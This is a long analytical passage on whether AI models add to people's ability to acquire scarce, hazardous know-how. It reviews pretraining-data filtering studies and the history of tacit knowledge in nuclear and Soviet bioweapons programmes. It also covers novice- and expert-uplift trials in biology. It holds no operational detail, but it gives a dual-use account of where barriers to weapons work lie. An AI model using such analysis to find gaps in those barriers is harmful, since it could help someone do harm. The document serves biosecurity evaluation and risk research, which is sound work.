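Sometimes a model fails even though its training text included the answer. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tested small models on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. A model with 1.4 billion parameters got only 17% right for the elements that its training text mentioned least. They then trained a version with extra parameters that switch on only for related topics, so that unrelated text can't overwrite what they store. This version got 83% right on the same elements, although the extra parameters in use at any time made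 the model only about 10% larger. The standard way of training had lost facts that a model could learn, so part of the steep drop for rare subjects is an engineering problem that developers may solve.

### What happens when developers remove the text

Some developers leave hazardous subjects out of a model's training text as a safety measure. This also tests whether models know less about subjects with little written about them, because it makes a well-documented subject rare in the training text. If models depend on text for their knowledge, a model trained without text on a subject should lack knowledge of it.

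In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about one document in twelve. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but are not hazardous themselves.

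The original test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge and common sense were intact.

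This is good evidence that the models' knowledge of the subject came from text about it, and that they couldn't reconstruct it from everything else they had read. It is weaker evidence that they depended on particular documents, because a filter that discards a twelfth of the training data will remove textbooks, news stories and much neighbouring science along with the research papers. A model that lost only the few most important papers might recover their content from the remaining text.

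Narrow gaps in a model's knowledge may be harder to create than broad ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training text, and that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. For example, a violin maker's memoir might include a page on hurdy-gurdy wheels. A list of works on hurdy-gurdies would leave out the memoir, but a model would have been trained on it. So a subject can be better documented than a list of works about it suggests.

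O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models that could read the missing material. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. But the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result shows that a model can find an answer in a text it is given, but not that it can follow a difficult paper or combine several.

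O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model with a search tool probably adds little, because the user could find the same information by searching. This objection is right for a fact stated in a plain sentence. It is weaker for a museum report that a beginner could have found but not understood, and their questions don't cover that case.

### How far general knowledge goes

Another reply is that a capable model can work out what it hasn't read. A repairer who understands wood, glue and vibrating strings can make sensible guesses about an unfamiliar instrument, and perhaps a model can too. If so, missing text should matter less for larger models, because they are better at this kind of reasoning.

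Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite in protein language models, which train on sequences of proteins' building blocks instead of words. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses in the training data. One test measured how well a model could rank the effects of mutations.

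As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on proteins from viruses, but 99% as much on all other proteins. The 36% is a rough measure of how far general knowledge of proteins could replace specific examples. It is very uncertain (13% to 60%) and varied with the kind of prediction. Filtering hurt larger models more because the unfiltered models learned so much more from the specific examples as they grew. Maiwald and colleagues mention two studies of text models that found the same trend.

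These results support the view that a model's knowledge depends on what its training data covers. But a protein model can't reason in words, test a hypothesis or request more information, and the text models in these studies were small by current standards. A current chatbot might do better by reasoning from general principles.

The closest thing to a test on a current model comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot wanted to limit misuse of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, so it removed material about cyberattacks from training. Constantin reports the scores on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

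| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Still, the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Most of the new skill didn't seem to depend on the material Moonshot took out.

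This result may not be a win for general reasoning, because the model probably still had whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the test also supplied each program's source code and a short hint, so the model could use that material and rely less on recall. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model from scratch without a whole subject, whereas Moonshot removed some later material from the training of a model that had already learned from a wide range of text. It isn't surprising that O'Brien and colleagues' model lost much more.

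Maier's account also suggests that models can gain knowledge from practice, which the argument from text leaves out. Moonshot traced the hacking skill partly to security-related text and partly to practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed the security tasks from this stage and kept the ordinary programming tasks. A model can pick up unwritten know-how this way, much as an apprentice does, but only on tasks that a computer can mark quickly and cheaply. Software tasks often meet that condition, but a model can't practise repairing hurdy-gurdies this way.

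### A test of answers that are hard to find

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the pessimistic view comes from *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), an exam of 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Specialists wrote the questions and aimed for ones whose answers are hard to find online. Many concern practical know-how or the interpretation of an image. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a test-taker scores only by selecting all of the correct statements and none of the others.

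Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, scored 43.8%. It outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. Today's models are much stronger than o3 in general, so its score is best read as a minimum for current ones.

Both scores understate the knowledge behind them because the marking is all-or-nothing. If a question lists five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. On the same assumption, o3's score corresponds to about 85% for each statement. The model is clearly ahead, but the experts still know a good deal, and the gap is smaller than "twice the score" suggests.

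o3 did better than it should have if models were weak wherever search engines are weak. This result has several possible explanations, which have different consequences for the scarcity hypothesis.

Answers that are "hard to find online" may still have been written down. The phrase describes what happens when a person searches for a limited time, and the answer might be in the appendix of a thesis, a supplier's manual or an old forum post that uses a different name for the problem. A model trained on all of these could have absorbed the answer, even though nobody typing a query would reach it. This would fit the scarcity hypothesis well, because the model would be supplying written knowledge that people can't get at.

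The model may also have worked some answers out from general biology. The format makes this easier, since a test-taker only has to judge the listed statements. Recognising that a proposed explanation makes no sense takes less knowledge than coming up with the right one, as a person with a failed experiment must. A model that relies on inference could help even where nothing has been written, but it would be less reliable there.

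Judging by the experts' low average, practical knowledge of this kind seems to be spread thinly among people who have each met different problems. Whoever wrote a question presumably knew the answer, but colleagues in the same speciality usually didn't get every statement right. A model trained on the writing of thousands of such people could know more than any one of them, even if everything it knew had been recorded by at least one of them.

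The exam can't separate recall from inference, because o3's training text isn't public. A cleaner test would use a harmless craft and a model whose training text is public. Researchers could ask instrument workshops for unpublished solutions to problems in their craft, then search the training text for any trace of them, roughly as Kandpal and colleagues did for quiz questions. If the model did well only on problems whose solutions had left a trace, its knowledge would be limited to what has been written down. If it also did well on the others, it would have to be inferring the answers.

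## The case that skill and materials matter more than information

Even if a model could answer every question about hurdy-gurdies correctly, a repairer would still need seasoned wood, a lathe, and enough practice to cut a wheel that runs true. People who emphasize skill and materials think most dangerous projects are like this. If they are right that information seldom decides whether a project succeeds, then it hardly matters how scarce that information was.

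Much of their evidence comes from weapons programmes, whose staff had far better information than the public and still struggled.

### Copying the atomic bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), argues that nuclear weapons depend on know-how held by people. The bomb could be "uninvented" in the limited sense that, if its designers retired without training anyone, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with all the physics textbooks available.

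*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same two authors, gives some of their evidence. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, expected the hard part to be making the plutonium or enriched uranium. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

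Copying the bomb was also slow. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of a bomb. The Soviet project had first-rate physicists and Stalin's backing, but it took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the American original, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

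These dates don't separate the effect of skill from that of materials, though. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, and better instructions for the bomb itself would not have sped that up. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* offers more direct evidence of a knowledge problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, says the Soviet team redid the calculations it had hoped to skip, because it had to check the stolen design before relying on it. Chatbot users also have to check the information they get, and are usually much less able to do so.

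MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that their research did not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is strongest for building a dependable arsenal, and someone who only wants to do harm may settle for much less.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether people could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. It hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject. It asked them to produce "a credible weapon design". They finished in 1967, after three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged that they had succeeded.

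This result is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because the physicists only had to design a weapon, not build one. The experiment left out most of the work that had occupied Los Alamos, as well as the need to obtain fissile material. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a partial list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including physicists, chemists, enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, a test site, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. An AI model might do some of the physicists' work, but it can't supply the fissile material.

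The experiment also bears on the scarcity hypothesis. Bomb design was secret and had no beginner's course, yet the written record was enough for people trained to understand it. A model would therefore have added little to their chance of success, though it might have saved them a lot of time. A novice would have gained far more help with the design, but that help would not have brought them any closer to building a bomb.

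### Programmes that had the documents

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) argues that expertise is the main barrier to making biological weapons, because the equipment has many legitimate uses. She compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller, covert ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In her view, analysts have wrongly modelled biological weapons on nuclear ones, where controlling the material controls the weapon.

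In the Hear This Idea interview, she gives the example of two Soviet institutes. One had developed a weapon and sent the other about 400 pages of documentation so it could begin production. The second institute tried for two years and failed. The developers then came to help in person, but it still took three more years, and the resulting product differed from the original. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

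Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames organisations for much of this. In a set of reviews of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Eden describes how rigid planning and secrecy led Soviet staff to focus on correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found the same constraints in the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that secrecy makes them worse because people who are hiding can't share what they learn. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, lost know-how when it moved its work to another site for security.

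Five programmes are a small sample, and the larger ones were trying to meet military standards. The Soviet Union did eventually produce biological weapons on a large scale, so a determined state could get past these obstacles. As Adalja (2015) points out in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that success is likelier in some contexts than in others, not that it is impossible.

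The bigger problem with using this history to play down AI is that the Soviet institute lacked knowledge. It had the equipment and the staff, but not something the developers knew and had left out of 400 pages. "Skill and materials" therefore combines two obstacles that AI might affect very differently. A chatbot can't provide a scarce material, but it might supply some of what experts leave out of their documents. How much it could supply depends on why they left it out.

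### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". How much a language model can help someone acquire such knowledge depends on whether it can be put into words at all.

Later researchers divided the idea into three kinds. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, define them roughly as follows:

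- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could put into words but usually don't, or that is hard to find when they have. A hurdy-gurdy maker may know which glue gives trouble in damp weather and never have had a reason to mention it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the glassblower's feel for glass that is about to sag.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. In a busy restaurant kitchen, the cooks know when to start each dish by watching each other, and no single cook could write out the whole routine.

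Only weak tacit knowledge fits the scarcity hypothesis. Someone could put this knowledge into words, but a learner can't find it, so a model that has picked up scattered traces of it could help a lot. For somatic knowledge, a model can describe a movement and comment on the result, but the learner still has to practise. People acquire communal knowledge by spending time working together.

An anecdote from the Hear This Idea interview suggests that experts can explain a good deal of their unspoken weapons knowledge when asked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do what his programme had done, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he ended by agreeing that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists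 reacted the same way. They had forgotten how much they knew but could explain it when asked.

She doubts that this helps AI much. She thinks documents always leave out what matters most, the internet contains only what people have put into words, and a person must still judge whether the work is going well. According to Egert's review, she says in the book that even know-how people could put into words can only be passed on through direct contact. o3's score on the virology exam is evidence against the strong form of this claim, although the exam did not test whether it could notice, unprompted, that an experiment was going wrong.

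Communal knowledge may also matter less than the history of large programmes suggests, because a person working alone has no team to coordinate. That person does have to cover every speciality, and a model with moderate competence in all of them could make the project more feasible. This uplift could occur even in subjects with excellent textbooks.

### SecureBio's reply

Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" has become a reassuring label for skills that vary greatly in difficulty. They order laboratory skills by how long a novice needs to acquire them. The times in the table below are theirs, but the last column is inferred from the evidence on what models know.

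| Skill | Time to learn | What a text-based model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hand techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Little, because lessons exist and practice is unavoidable |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Some, mainly planning and reminders |
| Recognising common faults | Weeks to months | A fair amount, if the learner reports the right signs |
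| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Possibly a lot, where others have recorded similar changes |
| Diagnosing a fault that no document covers | Years | Educated guesses that a novice can't easily check |

They cite the number of people who have the basic skills as evidence that others can learn them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an annual competition in engineering biology. Teenagers have done simple genetic work at home. These examples show that the skills can be taught, but most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, so the examples are weaker evidence about a person working alone.

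Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that no single step in biological work is conceptually hard, but each needs dozens of small judgements that people learn by repetition and from mentors. If a task takes 30 judgements and a novice gets each right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 30 right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Jia and colleagues answer that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Novices can also try again, and with three independent attempts the chance of at least one success rises to about 52%. But attempts aren't independent if the novice never finds out what went wrong and repeats the mistake, so a model that can find the fault would be valuable.

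The two sides disagree mostly about which skills a harmful project requires. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route needs only basic ones. If so, the fact that expert judgement takes years to develop is no safeguard. Neither side can settle this without publishing details that would help an attacker.

Jia and colleagues argue that the baseline is higher than people assume. If they are right, a model has less to contribute, as with the bakers, so their argument does not show that AI adds much risk. A model has more to contribute if the project also needs judgement that takes months or years to acquire, but that is where its advice is least certain.

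The essay promised a sequel on how AI is changing these barriers. Nine days later, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans addressed part of that question in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. SecureBio and RAND had re-examined the records of the Active Site trial, in which AI users did not succeed significantly more often than the internet-only group. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one task that began with a choice on paper and continued with hands-on work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis credited 56 of them with the right choice, but only 12 finished the task, so poor manual skill seemed to have stopped most of the rest.

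The participants' notebooks showed otherwise. Only 29 had used the right components and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Many of the others had made errors in their plans, and the chat transcripts showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice.

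So some failures that looked like a lack of skill were partly failures of information. Others were not, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still didn't finish. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the others, whose completion rate would then not have reached 41% even with the correct choice.

### Why a separate obstacle shrinks the gain

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) applied this view to AI most directly in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They describe biological harm as a chain that starts with an intention and an idea and ends with a release. Gathering information is typically an early stage, and later stages need materials, trained people and laboratories. They knew of no study that linked better access to information through AI with success later in the chain, so they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain. OpenAI had similarly concluded that non-experts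 using its o1 models would still lack hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of their time posed no immediate risk, but they called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that later ones would. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the conclusion about immediate risk is out of date, but the point about the chain is still relevant. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina still lists as unanswered how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. She adds that AI mainly helps with knowledge.

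Simple arithmetic shows why the answer matters. If a project needs both adequate knowledge and something else, such as a rare part, and the two are independent, then

chance of success = chance of knowing enough × chance of getting past the other obstacle

Take the invented instrument repair from earlier, and suppose it also needs a part that only one person in ten can get.

| Task (invented figures) | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
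|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a loaf | 70% | 78% | 8 points | 1.1 |
| Repairing the instrument, parts easy to get | 10% | 45% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Repairing the instrument, one in ten can get the part | 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |

The gain falls from 35 points to 3.5, while the ratio stays at 4.5. Even a perfect tutor could not get more than 10% of people through. In percentage points, AI now helps the bakers more than the repairers, although neither the teaching material nor the model has changed. Comparing fields by percentage points could therefore miss a real effect of scarcity if the badly taught fields also had the hardest materials to get. But a study that reported only ratios could not show whether the obstacle existed.

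The ratio stays the same only if knowledge and access are independent, and often they aren't. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials for a biological attack. Most of them are specialists, who need a model's help least. If everyone who could get the rare part were a professional repairer, and AI raised their success rate from 90% to 95%, the overall success rate would rise by only half a percentage point, and the ratio would be only 1.06.

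AI may also reduce the other obstacle. The repairer might use a model to learn which auctions to watch, or to find an easier part that works nearly as well. If that doubled the share of people who could get what they needed, from 10% to 20%, overall success would rise ninefold, from 1% to 9%. Treating skill and materials as fixed would then understate how much the model helped.

Obstacles also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Eden asked in 2016 whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold once new tools made biological work easier, and *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of the book, considers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley too optimistic on this point. If half of all repairers could get the part instead of a tenth, the same advice from the model would add 17.5 points instead of 3.5.

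## Whether studies of written tasks show larger gains where the internet helps least

Written tasks don't require materials or manual skill, which some people emphasize as obstacles, so they are a good place to look for the effect of information by itself. If the scarcity hypothesis is right, AI should raise scores most on tasks where novices with a search engine do badly because nobody has written a usable lesson.

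One study of written tasks found large gains on tests where novices with only the internet scored close to zero. It found no gain on the one task where the researchers gave every participant the key paper. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is strong evidence for it, because the tasks differed in many ways besides how well they were documented.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

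*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The researchers came mostly from Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, and SecureBio. They gave 57 recruits tasks from eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The AI group could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one model's answer against another's. The internet-only group had to avoid all AI, including the summaries at the top of search results.

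Ten of the participants, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the written questions between them over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, and usually only two people answered each question. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding or design task, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

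Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate", with an uncertainty range of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Overall accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times the baseline.

The odds ratio has an advantage for testing the scarcity hypothesis because a high baseline doesn't limit it. With an odds ratio of 4.16, the success rate on a well-taught task would rise from 60% to 86%, but the ratio of the two rates would be only 1.4.

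The study gives both groups' exact scores for some tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the odds ratios here treat them as success rates.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |
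| Coding task that nobody solved | 0 | 0 | 0 points | undefined | undefined |
| Long design task, key paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 | −4.8 points | 0.9 | 0.8 |

AI users also did better on the remaining benchmarks. For example, they scored 0.253 on a molecular biology test and 0.278 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad and very hard academic test.

### Which test shows the largest gain

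By ratio, AI helped most on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose writers chose questions partly because the answers are hard to find online. The test also had the lowest internet-only score above zero, so a supporter of the scarcity hypothesis would expect it to show the largest gain. By difference or odds ratio, AI helped most on a coding task, where the internet-only group did three times as well as on the virology test.

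The virology and pathogen tests give the best comparison, because the same ten people took both and both used all-or-nothing marking. The ratio is higher for the virology test, but the difference is larger for the pathogen test.

Even that ranking depends on the marking. If every question lists five statements, as in the earlier estimate for o3, the scores correspond to these rates for a single statement:

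| Test | Internet alone | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64% | 84% | 20 points |

The virology test now also shows a slightly larger gain when the gain is measured as a difference. Tossing a coin for each of the five virology statements would get them all right 3% of the time, and novices with the internet did hardly better. Zhang and colleagues also scored these tests by how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, and AI users were ahead at every checkpoint. So the gain is real, but which test shows the larger gain depends on how the tests are scored.

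The unsolved coding task has the opposite problem, because a score of zero in both groups could mean that AI added nothing, or that it helped people make progress but not enough to earn a mark. One AI user on that task reported learning some biology and said the models were good for explaining concepts and checking ideas, while an internet-only participant found web searches "completely ineffective" and had to watch a whole video course to understand one standard software tool.

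A low internet-only score is also a poor measure of scarcity. Beginners fail some questions because nobody has explained the subject to them, and others because the reasoning is hard even after a good explanation. An internet-only participant on the pathogen test complained that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand", which suggests that material on the subject existed but did not teach it to beginners. But that is one person's comment on one question, and Zhang and colleagues did not rate how well each question's subject was taught.

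Using the internet-only score as a stand-in for scarcity can also create a false pattern. The gain is the AI score minus the internet-only score, so an internet-only score that is low by chance makes both the scarcity and the gain look larger. Suppose novices' true rates on two tests are 10% without AI and 30% with it, a gain of 20 points on each. If the AI scores are 30% but the internet-only scores happen to be 5% and 15%, the measured gains are 25 and 15 points, and AI seems to help more where the internet helps less. All the written results come from only ten people, so errors of this size could easily occur.

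### Finding sources or passing on answers

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492, while novices using AI scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research skills, the figures were 0.605 and 0.422. Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, about twice what the novices scored with the models of 2025.

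About 80% of AI users asked a model for a direct answer at some point. If a novice copies the answer, the uplift is the model's score minus the novice's internet-only score, even if the novice learned nothing. A large gain then requires a question that the model can answer and the novice can't look up. Such a gain fits the scarcity hypothesis, but it doesn't involve the gradual teaching that would help with a long project.

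Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help they got (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% chose error detection, but Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern when they had a language model check participants' notes for signs of each kind of help. AI use raised the share of responses in which people corrected a major mistake by about 37 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 67. It made no clear difference to how often people did their own research or explained their own reasoning. If catching mistakes was what mattered, AI would help even in subjects where textbooks are easy to find.

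Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, because novices with AI outscored the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that back-and-forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early to limit the effect on the results.

### When everyone already had the paper

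The longest task was a virology design problem. Participants spent up to two hours learning the background, then up to 11 more hours on the problem's six parts. Unlike in the other tasks, the researchers gave both groups a published paper describing the method the problem relied on. The internet-only group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, too small a difference to show that either group did better.

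Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the advantage of having AI by turning a literature search into a reading exercise. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, the company's summary of the study, says the paper "likely reduced the marginal benefit" of AI. One internet-only participant similarly found the task "more manageable without an LLM" than other tasks because it didn't require finding and summarizing information.

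If that explanation is right, it is some of the most direct evidence for the scarcity hypothesis, because a single source would have made the difference between a large uplift and none. It would also suggest that AI helped more by finding the specialist paper than by explaining it. Giving people the paper replaces only the finding, so AI users should still have come out ahead if the model's explanations mattered a great deal. Perhaps the participants, who all had technical backgrounds, could read the paper well enough by themselves. People without that background might have needed the explanations more.

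The task had several problems, and they don't all weaken the result in the same way.

The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the sixth part. Three of the ten marking criteria depended on that section, so the researchers marked participants on the other seven. Both groups had the same instructions and marking, so the mistake can't easily explain why AI users failed to pull ahead. The mistake matters more when comparing participants with models working alone, because the models had the full instructions.

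Refusals are a more serious alternative explanation. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on this task without human participants, two refused most or all of the requests. Participants could switch to a model that answered, and across the whole study 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. But that figure is based on what people happened to write in their notes, and it also covers tasks that the models were less likely to refuse. If the models were least helpful on this task, the AI group would have lost its advantage whether or not anyone supplied a paper.

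The models also didn't receive the paper, so unless a participant pasted in the relevant passages, a model might have been giving advice without the text that the participant had open. This could have turned a small advantage into a small disadvantage. However, the models working alone consistently found suitable literature, so the missing paper probably wasn't a complete handicap.

Only 15 people did the task, or seven or eight per group if the split was even. A study that small could easily miss a moderate gain. The groups tied on the first part, AI users were clearly better on the fourth, and the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth. If a paper had made AI redundant, the groups would more likely have scored about the same on every part.

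The main difficulty is that nobody did the same task without the paper. Zhang and colleagues compared the task with others that differed in content, length and marking, and proposed their explanation after seeing the scores. The explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone gives the paper to only half the participants.

### A topic that hardly anyone had written about

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tests the pessimistic view that AI will help little when a subject has almost no written record. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had helped write a long technical report on a biological hazard that few people had considered. Before the report was published, he recruited 12 people with graduate training in biology who did not know its conclusions and asked them to predict some.

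Esvelt randomly assigned ten participants to use Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic, along with web search, and two to use web search alone. Everyone had one hour. He wrote a marking scheme from the technical report and used copies of the same model to apply it.

| Who or what produced the answer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Biologists with AI and web search | 28.5 |
| Biologists with web search alone | 43.5 |
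| The most relevant magazine article, marked the same way | 36 |
| The same model, questioned by Esvelt himself | 80 |

The biologists did no better with AI. The model's mistaken claims misled many of them, as the pessimistic view would predict for a subject where readers have little to check an answer against. But the web-only group had just two people and the difference was not statistically significant, so the study can't show that AI made anyone worse.

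Esvelt's own score complicates the pessimistic reading, because the model gave him a much better answer than it gave the other biologists, even though he tried not to give it any hints. A smaller model scored only 5 when he questioned it. So the larger model could work out much of the right answer, but people who didn't already know where to look couldn't get it to do so. Esvelt acknowledges that he probably helped by avoiding irrelevant topics. In thinly documented fields, people who know which questions to ask may be as scarce as people who know the answers.

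Sonnet 3.5 is now two years old, and current models might find the right line of reasoning without an informed user. The result is therefore better evidence of what kind of problem this is than of where the limit is today.

### Early null results

Two studies from early 2024 had already compared AI with the internet alone and found little difference. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan a hypothetical attack, some with AI and some without. RAND, which published the study, says it found no measurable change in risk from the models of the time. Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a company that trains and certifies people in AI, plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference chance could easily produce. Plans were slightly better with one of the two models tested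 and worse with the other.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everybody answered five research questions in a session of up to five hours. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the difference in the other group was 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI notes that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

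These studies are dated, because GPT-4 could not browse the web in the OpenAI trial and current models are far more capable, but one observation is still relevant. OpenAI reviewed participants' search histories and concluded that useful sources were easier to find than it had expected. If so, the internet-only group had a stronger baseline than the designers had assumed, and the scarcity hypothesis would predict a small gain. A weak model would also produce a small gain, so the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

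### Trials with expert users

Anthropic has since run trials in which biologists with doctorates, but no expertise in weapons, attempt long written tasks with or without a model. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, graders counted the critical failures in each participant's plan. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the tests, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in plans made with the model and 11.6 in plans made with the internet alone.

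That is a reduction of more than 60%, but a plan with four critical failures still fails. The uplift is therefore large if measured by mistakes but could be zero if measured by workable plans. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the same evaluations, reports that graders in a separate trial with a broader scenario found no plan that the model had substantially helped with and that could credibly be carried out.

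The trials are also noisy. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, reports an average of 6.6 failures for people using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. Newer models generally know more, so differences between the participants may explain why the Opus 4.6 group had more failures.

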